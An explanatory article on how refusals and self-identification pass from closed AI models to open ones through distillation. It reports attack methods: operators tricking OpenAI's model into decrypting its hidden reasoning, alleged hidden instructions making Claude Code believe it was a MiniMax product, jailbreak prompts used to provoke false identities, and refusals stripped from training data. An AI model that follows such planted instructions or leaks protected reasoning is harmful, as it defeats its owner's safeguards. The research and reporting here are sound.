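# How safety behavior passes from closed AI models to open ones through training on their outputs

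## How closed models' answers get into open models

Many open chat models learned part of their behavior from text written by ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other commercial systems. Some developers trained on this text openly, some allegedly did so in secret, and others collected web pages that happened to contain chatbot answers. Along with skills, the open models may have learned the commercial models' ways of refusing dangerous requests, their stated values and sometimes their names.

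People can use a closed model only through its owner's service. The owner keeps the training data and the weights (the numbers that make up the model) private. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer may still withhold the training data. A few open-data models, such as OLMo, also come with all of their training data. Most widely used open-weight models do not, so outsiders have to infer where a given behavior came from.

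### How a model learns to refuse

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Pre-training sets those probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a very large amount of raw text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for its DeepSeek-V3 model, according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. Given a question about poisons, it might produce an answer, more questions or a passage from a detective novel.

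In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations and train the model to predict the replies. If the examples include refusals, the model learns to refuse similar requests.

In preference training, people or other models compare or grade possible replies. A separate reward model learns to predict these judgments, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Safety post-training is the part of these later stages that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules.

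### Three forms of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. To see how its forms differ, suppose a user makes a request that the teacher usually declines. For the first token of its reply, the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 70%, "Sure" 20% and "That" 10%. Before distillation, the student gives "Sorry" 30%, "Sure" 60% and "That" 10%.

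In the simplest method, the developer sends prompts to the teacher, saves the answers and uses them for supervised fine-tuning, as if people had written them. If a saved answer begins with "Sorry", training makes "Sorry" more probable in the student. The saved answer doesn't show how probable the alternatives were, such as a 20% chance that the teacher would have begun with "Sure".

If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn to match them directly. Training then minimizes

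$$-\sum_a q(a)\,\log \pi(a)$$

at every position in the text, where *q(a)* is the teacher's probability for token *a* and *π(a)* is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree, so a single position carries information that would otherwise take many sampled answers to estimate. The two methods still aim at the same target. As Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains, sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, because likely tokens turn up in it more often. An owner who hides the probabilities therefore makes copying slower and noisier, but a developer with enough saved answers can still teach a student roughly how often to refuse.

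In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer instead of the teacher, and the teacher scores each token. If the student opens with "Sure", and gave that token a probability of 60% while the teacher gave it 20%, the penalty is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, and training makes that opening less likely. In a post on the method, Thinking Machines Lab compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of your own moves. The student is corrected on its own mistakes, which a strong teacher's answers might never contain. The method also takes less computing time than reinforcement learning. The post cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen team in which a student reached 74.4% on a competition mathematics test after 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning.

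### Why a closed teacher normally offers only its text

The Qwen team could do this because it owned the teacher. Probability matching and token-by-token scoring both need the teacher's token probabilities, which a closed model's owner rarely provides. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-5 as an example of a teacher whose text is all that outsiders can get. The paper also notes that two models may split text into tokens differently, in which case their probabilities cannot be matched directly.

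The companies' own documentation mostly supports this. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, which would allow partial probability matching. But the option covers only tokens that OpenAI's model generates, so a developer cannot submit a student's answer and get a score for every token. Support also varies by model. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted the error message to expect from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

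Anthropic is stricter about sharing token probabilities. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which covers an interface for software written to OpenAI's format, lists requests for these probabilities as "ignored" and the corresponding field in the reply as always empty. That interface also omits the reasoning Claude generates before it answers, though Anthropic's main interface can return a summary. Someone who collects Claude's refusals through these interfaces therefore gets the refusals and at most a summary of the reasoning behind them.

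Researchers have found substitutes for the missing scores. Ye and colleagues trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell GPT-5-Chat's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that the discriminator rated highly. After training on 200,000 examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 52.1 on a test of everyday chat prompts judged by GPT-4o, and GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes other substitutes that turn differences between the teacher's and student's answers into a written grading rubric. A developer can also ask the closed model to grade the student's answer in words. All of these methods work from text, and none recovers the token probabilities.

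The training method affects how much of the teacher's phrasing the student picks up. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, the student trained by plain fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the discriminator-trained student did, even though its answers scored lower. Two students of one teacher can therefore differ in how much they sound like it, which makes it harder to identify a teacher by its stock phrases.

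### Four parts of a refusal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot from an invented company, Northfield, how to open a neighbor's front door without a key. The chatbot replies: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Entering someone's home without permission is illegal. As an AI developed by Northfield, I aim to keep people safe." This reply has four parts, and each could change independently.

| Part | In Northfield's reply | A variant that changes mainly this part |
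|---|---|---|
| Decision | The chatbot gives no instructions | The same apology and warning, followed by instructions |
| Wording | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" | "That's not something I'll do" |
| Reasons | The act is illegal | The neighbor has a right to privacy |
| Self-description | "As an AI developed by Northfield" | No company name, or another company's |

A student model can pick up any of these without the others. A developer who fine-tunes on Northfield's answers can use a text search to delete every sentence containing the company's name, but leave the refusals in place. Another might remove all the refusals but miss the name in a few greetings.

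*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) records DeepSeek-R1 calling itself "an AI developed by OpenAI" while answering, rather than refusing, a question about open-source contributors. The test set the question in a science-fiction story meant to draw out such a slip, so the example shows that the association existed in the model but not how often ordinary users would see it. It also doesn't show where the model's refusals came from.

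Student models seem to pick up a teacher's style easily. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models and the older GPT-2 on conversations with ChatGPT. When ChatGPT had answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before this training and 81% after it, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. On broad tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students improved little or got worse. But their output became less toxic, and the researchers concluded that the students had learned to abstain from some requests much as ChatGPT did. However, a toxicity score can't show whether a student has learned to refuse or has only copied the wording of refusals, and a model that has learned only the wording may apologize and then answer a harmful request anyway.

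### The routes

Inheritance here means that a student behaves a certain way because it learned from a teacher's text, directly or indirectly. This happens in four main ways.

In **deliberate distillation**, a developer queries a closed model and trains another model on its answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls that use legitimate but accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission.

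Anthropic argues that models made by illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain" the teacher's safeguards, which seems to contradict what Gudibande and colleagues found about refusals. Anthropic's post includes no measurements of this, and the company has a commercial and political interest in the claim. Both could be right, because a student can learn refusals from a dataset only if it contains some, or contains text that teaches the same caution in another way. The campaigns Anthropic describes mostly sought coding, tool use and reasoning, and a teacher has little reason to refuse ordinary requests of that sort. Gudibande and colleagues used conversations from the general public, who ask for all kinds of things, so their data was more likely to include refusals.

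**Reuse of public datasets.** Once somebody has saved a closed model's answers, other developers can train on them for years. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the people who build distillation datasets often publish them. Gudibande and colleagues gathered their broad collection without querying OpenAI, using ChatGPT conversations that users had already posted online. One sharing site supplied about 90,000 dialogues, of which roughly 50,000 remained after cleaning.

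An open model can also pick up a closed model's habits indirectly, by training on another open model's answers. For example, DeepSeek has published smaller models that it trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. If R1 had picked up a turn of phrase from OpenAI's models, the smaller models could have it too, even though their last training set contained only R1's text. A model's lineage includes every model and dataset in this sequence, but its documentation may describe only the last step.

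**AI-written preference labels.** A closed model can also influence a student by judging replies. *DeepSeek-R1* illustrates the method, with DeepSeek's own V3 model as the judge. V3 compared each pair of replies four times, with their order shuffled, and DeepSeek averaged the scores. It kept the 66,000 pairs whose scores clearly differed and used them to train a reward model for helpfulness.

If a developer uses a closed model to grade a student model's replies, the student learns to produce replies that the closed model rates highly. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading. A grader that consistently favors refusals can teach the student to refuse, and perhaps to give certain reasons for refusing. When the student writes all the replies itself, it has no obvious way to pick up the grader's wording or name, so a search of its training data for the closed model's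 phrases could find nothing even though the closed model had influenced it.

A model can also inherit another's behavior by accident, when chatbot text on the web ends up in its pre-training data. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that "some web pages contain a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers" and that its base model may have learned from them indirectly. The company says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books for pre-training and did not deliberately add OpenAI's output in its final phase. Outsiders cannot check this without the data, and the statement covers only pre-training. Still, any developer that has crawled the web since ChatGPT became popular has probably collected some of its answers, including developers of other closed models.

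### Inheritance and convergent training

Two models can also refuse in similar ways without either having learned from the other. In convergent training, two developers independently produce the same behavior because their goals, methods or human-written data are similar. Both want to avoid lawsuits and bad press. Both may write guidelines against helping with burglary, pay people to follow them, and pre-train on the same decades of polite customer-service English. Both chatbots are therefore likely to apologize and decline when asked for such help.

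Developers can arrive at similar refusals independently, but this explains some parts of a refusal better than others. If two models both refuse to give burglary advice and cite its illegality, that is weak evidence of inheritance, since almost any developer would want the refusal and illegality is an obvious reason to give. Several identical sentences in a row are harder to explain as coincidence. It is hardest to explain why a model would name another company as its developer, because no developer sets out to teach its model that a competitor built it. Even then, the model might have learned the association from human-written news stories about ChatGPT, which contain no refusals.

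Both explanations can be true. A student may pick up a refusal from a teacher's answers and then receive its own developer's safety training, which rewards the same refusal. Researchers could test the teacher's influence by training the student again without the teacher's text and seeing whether it still refuses. For a large commercial model, nobody outside the company can run that test, and it would be expensive for the company.

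This matters to safety research because so much of it relies on open-weight models. Researchers can look inside these models, alter them and repeat each other's experiments, which owners of closed models don't normally allow. When a result from an open model also appears in a closed one, the open model may have learned the behavior from the closed one's answers. The two results are independent evidence that the behavior is a general feature of chat models only if it arose separately in each. The more the open model learned from the closed one, the less the second result adds. Gudibande and colleagues raised a version of this problem early on, warning that imitation models make some scientific questions hard to answer because their training includes a proprietary model that nobody can inspect.

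## Datasets, company disclosures and accusations

The developers of the first popular open chat models generally named the closed models that generated their training text. Many of these early datasets can be downloaded, so anyone can count the refusals in them. By 2026, much of the information about which models were trained on another model's outputs came from the owners of closed models, who were accusing competitors of secretly collecting their models' answers. These companies have mostly published totals and lists of skills.

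### Open models that named their teachers

Researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca in March 2023. They began with 175 hand-written tasks, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write thousands more in the same style, with answers, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on the result. They published the generated text, which had cost less than $500 to produce.

A group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released Vicuna later that month. They trained it on conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. Gudibande and colleagues also used data from ShareGPT. The site's conversations probably contained more refusals than Stanford's data, which consisted mostly of harmless tasks such as rewriting a sentence.

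Researchers at Tsinghua University made the UltraChat dataset by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, with one playing the user. The company Hugging Face trained its Zephyr model on part of UltraChat, starting from a base model by the French company Mistral. In a second stage, it trained Zephyr on preference data from another closed model, GPT-4, which had graded answers by various models.

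| Model or dataset | Training material | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 instructions with answers | text-davinci-003 |
| Vicuna (2023) | About 70,000 ShareGPT conversations | ChatGPT |
| OpenChat, first version (2023) | About 70,000 ShareGPT conversations, some 6,000 of them with GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| UltraChat (2023) | About 1.5 million simulated conversations | ChatGPT |
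| Zephyr (2023) | About 200,000 UltraChat conversations, then graded answers to about 64,000 prompts | ChatGPT for text, GPT-4 for grades |

Some of these students also picked up their teacher's name. In *Overfit on ChatGPT data*, macadeliccc (2023), a user of OpenChat 3.5, posted a conversation in which the model credited its abilities to OpenAI and, when asked, agreed that OpenAI had made it. A member of the OpenChat team replied that the training data included ShareGPT and that "we haven't filtered keywords like ChatGPT", but also suggested that most open models might make this mistake anyway because of their pre-training data. A single conversation can't distinguish between these two explanations, deliberate distillation and web leakage.

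A later Zephyr model shows that filtering the last dataset may not be enough. When SilentWraith, in *Trained with chatgpt outputs*, asked the model who it was, it answered that OpenAI had trained it. Hugging Face's team replied that the creator of the source dataset had aggressively removed such statements, and blamed the base model. Another commenter reported the same problem in other models built on Mistral's. If they were right, the association with OpenAI came from an earlier stage of training, for which Mistral has not released the data. The team's remedy was to begin each conversation with an instruction identifying the model as Zephyr, which changes the answers users see but doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

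### Hartford's filtered datasets

In 2023 the software engineer Eric Hartford began publishing "uncensored" versions of open chat models. He argued that models such as Alpaca and Vicuna refused requests because their training data came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to refuse. He removed refusals and answers he considered biased from the data, then repeated the training on the rest.

One of his starting points was WizardLM, a dataset of about 70,000 instructions and answers produced with ChatGPT. Filtering for stock phrases such as "as an AI language model" left about 55,000. Such a search also removes helpful answers that contain those phrases and can miss unusually worded refusals, so the share removed, about a fifth, is not a reliable measure of how often ChatGPT refused.

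Hartford's models come closest, in the early record, to an experiment on whether models inherit safety behavior. He kept the same teacher, kind of base model and training recipe, but removed refusals from the training data. Users found the resulting models much more willing to answer, as his explanation predicts. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because his filter also removed other material and he aimed to release usable models, not to measure refusal rates.

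Hugging Face similarly removed the caution built into the datasets used to train Zephyr, but for a different reason. Its developers reported that the removal improved Zephyr's score on a chat benchmark, and they warned that the model would probably produce problematic text on request. A distilled model can therefore lack its teacher's refusals because someone deleted them from the training data. This is easy to check in the published datasets, which is one reason they are more useful here than the later accusations.

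### Terms that forbid training on outputs

When Alpaca came out, OpenAI's terms already prohibited using its output to develop competing models, and the Stanford team cited this as a reason to limit Alpaca to noncommercial use. But a commenter in the thread about OpenChat asked whether training on ChatGPT conversations was now "an accepted convention" or might cause licensing trouble, and got no reply.

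The rule does not cover a lot of distillation. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google distills its smaller Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics commonly distill commercial models for research. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, distinguishes "authorized" from "adversarial" distillation. In a February 2026 memo to Congress, OpenAI said customers may not use its outputs "to create imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities" (quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*).

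These distinctions about permission don't change what a student learns from a given set of answers, but they do affect what developers disclose. A developer that names a closed teacher may be admitting to a breach of contract, so documentation that names no teacher is weak evidence that the model had none.

### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

The accusations go back at least to DeepSeek-R1's release in early 2025. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting the reasoning that OpenAI's models normally hide from users. Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning around the same time, and the post suggests this was likely because it feared distillation.

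In February 2026 the companies began to publish figures. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests aimed at cloning Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic then alleged that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic broke the total down as follows:

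| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Stated basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, "censorship-safe" replies to political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, image understanding | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
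| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that fitted its product roadmap |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Even DeepSeek's share is more than twice the number of conversations used to train Vicuna, so all three alleged campaigns were large enough to change how a model talks. The volumes alone can't establish whether they were large enough to explain a laboratory's progress.

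Anthropic's evidence is strongest on access and intent. It could see the requests, the payment methods that accounts shared and the synchronized traffic across accounts. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic switched to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use. But Anthropic did not publish the exchanges or the metadata, so outsiders can't check its attributions. Anthropic also could not see which answers a laboratory kept, how the laboratory mixed them with other data, or what training followed.

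Some of the exchanges may not have been used as training answers. Anthropic says distillers also use Claude to write tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the student model learns from its own attempts rather than from Claude's solutions.

The stated targets do not include refusals. Anthropic's post gives one sample prompt, an approximation of those the company had seen, with instructions for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning.

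The item on the list closest to a refusal is DeepSeek's alleged request for "censorship-safe" answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to teach its own models to steer away from such subjects. If so, DeepSeek decided to avoid these subjects, and Claude supplied only the wording. A researcher who found Claude-like wording in a DeepSeek model's evasions might wrongly conclude that the model had inherited Claude's rules.

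### Larger campaigns and stolen reasoning

In a June letter, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, it put Alibaba's total at 151 million for May to July alone and said the target was Claude's written reasoning, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The article covers accusations against seven laboratories, including Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

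One method alleged in September matters more for refusals than the totals do. The Hacker News quotes Anthropic as saying that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude, then trained on Claude's responses. In other cases, laboratories allegedly redirected their users' requests to Claude without telling them, or bought transcripts from resellers who had secretly saved their customers' conversations.

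Like the ShareGPT conversations, these exchanges probably include some refusals, even if the laboratory only wanted the coding answers. The laboratory could have filtered them out. Anthropic's description makes it plausible that the laboratory's model inherited refusals by accident, but Anthropic does not say how many refusals the exchanges contained or whether the laboratory kept them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, concerns hidden reasoning rather than ordinary answers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, explains how the campaign's operators obtained this reasoning. OpenAI's service gave users the model's reasoning in encrypted form. The operators copied the encrypted text into a separate conversation and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out, so they didn't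 have to break the encryption themselves.

On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users, about four each, so no single account would have stood out. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when the company shut the operation down. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but said it was unclear whether all of the activity was connected. Johnson notes that the company, citing security, gave no technical evidence for the attribution.

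When a model declines a request, its final answer often omits the reasons, while its hidden reasoning may cover the possible harm and the rule that applies. A student model trained on reasoning transcripts might therefore learn the teacher's reasons for refusing as well as its decision to refuse. However, OpenAI described the aim as extracting reasoning capabilities and did not report how many of the transcripts involved dangerous requests.

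### The US government's account

In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, endorsed and extended the accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that these companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

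The agencies list a broader range of skills than Anthropic does. Besides coding and reasoning, they include legal work, creative writing, answering questions, coaching and, in Alibaba's case, customer-service dialogue. Tone and tact matter in conversations like these, and users are more likely to make requests that the teacher model refuses. Still, the agencies do not mention refusals or safety training among the things the companies sought.

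They pair particular students with particular teachers, which would be very useful for tracing a model's lineage. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 supposedly learned from GPT-4o, and its Kimi-K3 supposedly learned from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one illicit distillation case involved Claude's Fable or Mythos-class models, which is consistent with the second pairing.

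The entry for DeepSeek is less reliable. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and they describe R1 as released in early 2025. But the oldest Claude on the list, Claude 3.7, came out about a month after R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek couldn't have used any of these to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models, but the list as written can't be used to establish which models R1 was trained on.

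The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax inserted hidden instructions to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, believe it was a MiniMax product. They don't explain why. One possible effect is that Claude's answers would have identified it as a MiniMax model, so MiniMax could train on them without deleting Anthropic's name. A model trained on those answers might share much of Claude's behavior and still correctly identify MiniMax as its developer.

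### Access defenses

The accused laboratories could not open accounts directly because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic says they used resellers whose networks mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests and replaced each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic responded by tightening identity checks, using software to look for coordinated traffic, and sharing information with other companies.

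By October, Anthropic was reporting that its defenses were working. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, ties the improvement to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning and gives the same measurement as 10 to 100 times fewer extracted reasoning tokens. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* names Zhipu and Moonshot as examples of laboratories that used fraudulent accounts to extract this reasoning.

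If the reduction mainly concerns reasoning, it may have done little to stop distillers from collecting final answers, which include refusals. Because refusals are short, copying how Claude declines requests would take far less text than copying how it programs.

NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. This could complicate research on inheritance, because the student model would train on slightly different responses from those the public gets. Researchers who later compare the student with the public model may find less resemblance than the volume of copying would suggest.

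### Replies and critics

The accused companies have said little in public about the specific charges. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for China's state-run *Global Times*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was a standard industry technique. DeepSeek had earlier said that it did not deliberately add OpenAI's output in the final phase of pre-training, but that statement doesn't address the later claims about Claude.

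China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the US government on September 9. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The second point is true, and the accusers agree with it, but it doesn't address the allegation about fake accounts.

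Huxiu's essay *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("The founders of China's large-model companies are politically foolish", 2026) makes a more detailed criticism. It argues that Anthropic grouped three different complaints under the label "distillation attack": breach of contract, fraudulent accounts and the silent forwarding of users' requests. According to the essay, Anthropic did this to persuade Congress to outlaw training on another model's outputs, which would otherwise be a commercial dispute. The essay criticizes the Chinese founders just as strongly for failing to foresee this, and contrasts them with ByteDance, which it says banned distillation after its experience with TikTok. Its argument does not depend on denying that distillation took place.

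Critics in the United States have focused on Anthropic's own conduct and on how much distillation contributes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports a skeptical reaction online and notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of pirated books. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects to treating distillation as theft and urges policymakers to ask how much it contributes before they restrict it. The security-policy site Just Security takes the threat seriously but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability a given distillation campaign adds.

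The accusers stand to gain from being believed. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, connected the dispute with Alibaba to Anthropic's planned stock-market listing and to whether a leading AI company can defend its advantage from cheap copies. Anthropic also favors controls on exports of advanced chips to China and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that a House committee unanimously approved a bill in April to identify and punish distillation campaigns. These interests are a reason to want independent evidence for the claims that go beyond traffic, though they don't make the traffic figures wrong.

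### The claim that distilled models lose safeguards

The most important of these claims for the study of inheritance is Anthropic's claim that distilled models lack their teachers' protections. Anthropic gave no measurements to support it. OpenAI made a similar claim in its February memo, warning of missing guardrails and, in words quoted by The Deep View, "dangerous outputs in high-risk domains".

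The claim covers two kinds of safeguard. One kind operates outside the model. A company that sells access to a closed model can screen requests and answers with separate software, ban abusive customers and keep records. Training on the closed model's outputs cannot pass these protections to a student model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. The companies are right about this, though it is equally true of open-weight models that were never trained on a closed model's outputs.

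The other kind is the model's own tendency to refuse, which depends partly on whether the developer leaves refusals in the training data. The agencies describe "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" that the Chinese companies used to spot tampered answers. A laboratory with such checks could easily discard refusals too. If it keeps them, the student may learn to refuse, which is what Hartford was trying to prevent. Researchers can test the claim by training students on a teacher's answers, with and without refusals, and then sending them dangerous requests.

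## What deployed models call themselves and how they refuse

Anyone can question a finished model, even when its developer reveals nothing about its training data. Researchers have done this to compare what models call themselves, how they refuse requests, how they write and what values they express. They have found many similarities, but these can come from deliberate distillation, from web training data that happens to contain other models' outputs, or from developers independently training for similar behavior.

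### Asking a model its name

In March 2026, the post *Some models don’t identify with their official name* used Claude to question 102 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Each model received 32 prompts, such as "What is your name?", "Introduce yourself" and "hi", with many questions in both English and Chinese. Repeats brought the total to 56 requests per model. A program then searched the answers, and any visible reasoning, for the names of other models and companies.

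The post's introduction says that 36 models gave another model's name at least once, but its results section says that 38 did and that 64 always gave their official name. Since 38 and 64 add up to 102, 38 must be the right figure.

DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate of wrong names, at 77%, and called itself ChatGPT in its reasoning. It was followed by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (39%), Step 3.5 Flash (27%), Mercury 2 (23%) and DeepSeek V3 (16%). The total of 38 includes any model that gave a wrong name even once in 56 tries, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is in ordinary use.

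Companies often begin each conversation with a hidden instruction that tells the model its name. The sweep used no such instruction, and it excluded 25 models, including several from MiniMax, because every available provider added one. The sweep therefore offers no evidence about MiniMax, the company behind the largest of the three campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026.

Kimi K2.5 answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude, which fits Anthropic's claim that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, collected millions of Claude's answers. But a wrong name doesn't prove distillation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave wrong names, though only in Chinese. It said it was ChatGPT when asked its name, and it said DeepSeek when asked which company had developed it. Anthropic is unlikely to have trained Claude on the outputs of DeepSeek, which it accuses of copying Claude.

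A commenter on the post called this kind of inference "extremely unlikely" to be right, noting that some models with training data from before 2022, and no training on a name of their own, called themselves Siri or Alexa. Nobody had distilled these models from Siri, and they were probably repeating the name of the best-known assistant in their training text. Similarly, Chinese web pages probably contain many conversations with DeepSeek, and Anthropic may have taught Claude its name mostly in English.

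Web text could also explain why DeepSeek's models call themselves ChatGPT. Kimi K2.5 called itself Claude when greeted in English. Web text explains this less well, because ChatGPT is far better known than Claude in English. Kimi seems more likely to have learned the name by training on Claude's text, perhaps indirectly. The name doesn't show whether Moonshot collected that text deliberately or whether it included any refusals.

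Other data confirm how much the language matters. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, a 2026 page from another model-access service, reports how often models identify themselves correctly in ten languages. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 67% of the time in Chinese and 100% in German. A model called hy3-preview did so 98% of the time in Chinese and 1% in French. Some of these failures may be answers that give no name. Still, a researcher who tests a model in only one language could easily draw the wrong conclusion about it.

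An earlier study, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), used 77 questions about identity to test 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. To look for the cause, the researchers also compared the models' word choices, including how often each used different parts of speech. Versions of the same model made similar choices, while the models that misidentified themselves differed clearly from others. The researchers concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, and did not come from copying.

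Their comparison is evidence against the crudest form of copying, in which a company relabels someone else's model, but it is much weaker evidence against distillation. A student model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers would also have its own base model and other training data, so its overall word choice could differ from ChatGPT's.

The study also shows that a model giving its own name is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on another model's outputs. Users had earlier seen Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, name OpenAI as its developer, but by the time of the study it gave its own name every time.

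### Provoking wrong names

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, the source of the earlier example in which DeepSeek-R1 said OpenAI had developed it, introduced two measures. The first, identity consistency evaluation, uses jailbreak prompts, which rely on role-play and similar tricks, to get around a model's training on its own name. It starts with 50 questions on topics such as the model's developer, location and partners. A program called GPTFuzz inserts these questions into jailbreak prompts, keeps the prompts that work, varies them and tries again.

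Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each answer with a short statement of the facts about the tested model. The score is the share of attempts that produce a contradiction, and it comes in three versions:

- The loose score counts any contradiction about the model's identity.
- The strict score counts only answers in which the model claims to be another known model or to come from another known developer.
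- The hard score requires a name or similar keyword in the answer and none in the prompt, so that the prompt can't have suggested it.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.34 on the loose version, 0.25 on the strict one and 0.07 on the hard one. The keyword rule therefore removes nearly three-quarters of its strict failures, which suggests that the prompts influenced many of the wrong names. The researchers acknowledge that some of their jailbreak templates steer the model strongly.

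GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. When the researchers checked samples from four of the models by hand, they agreed with at least 96% of the strict failures the judge model had flagged. The models did give wrong names for themselves, but the scores don't show where they learned them.

The researchers also compared base models with versions of the same models after tuning to act as assistants. The base models had much higher strict scores:

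| Model | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

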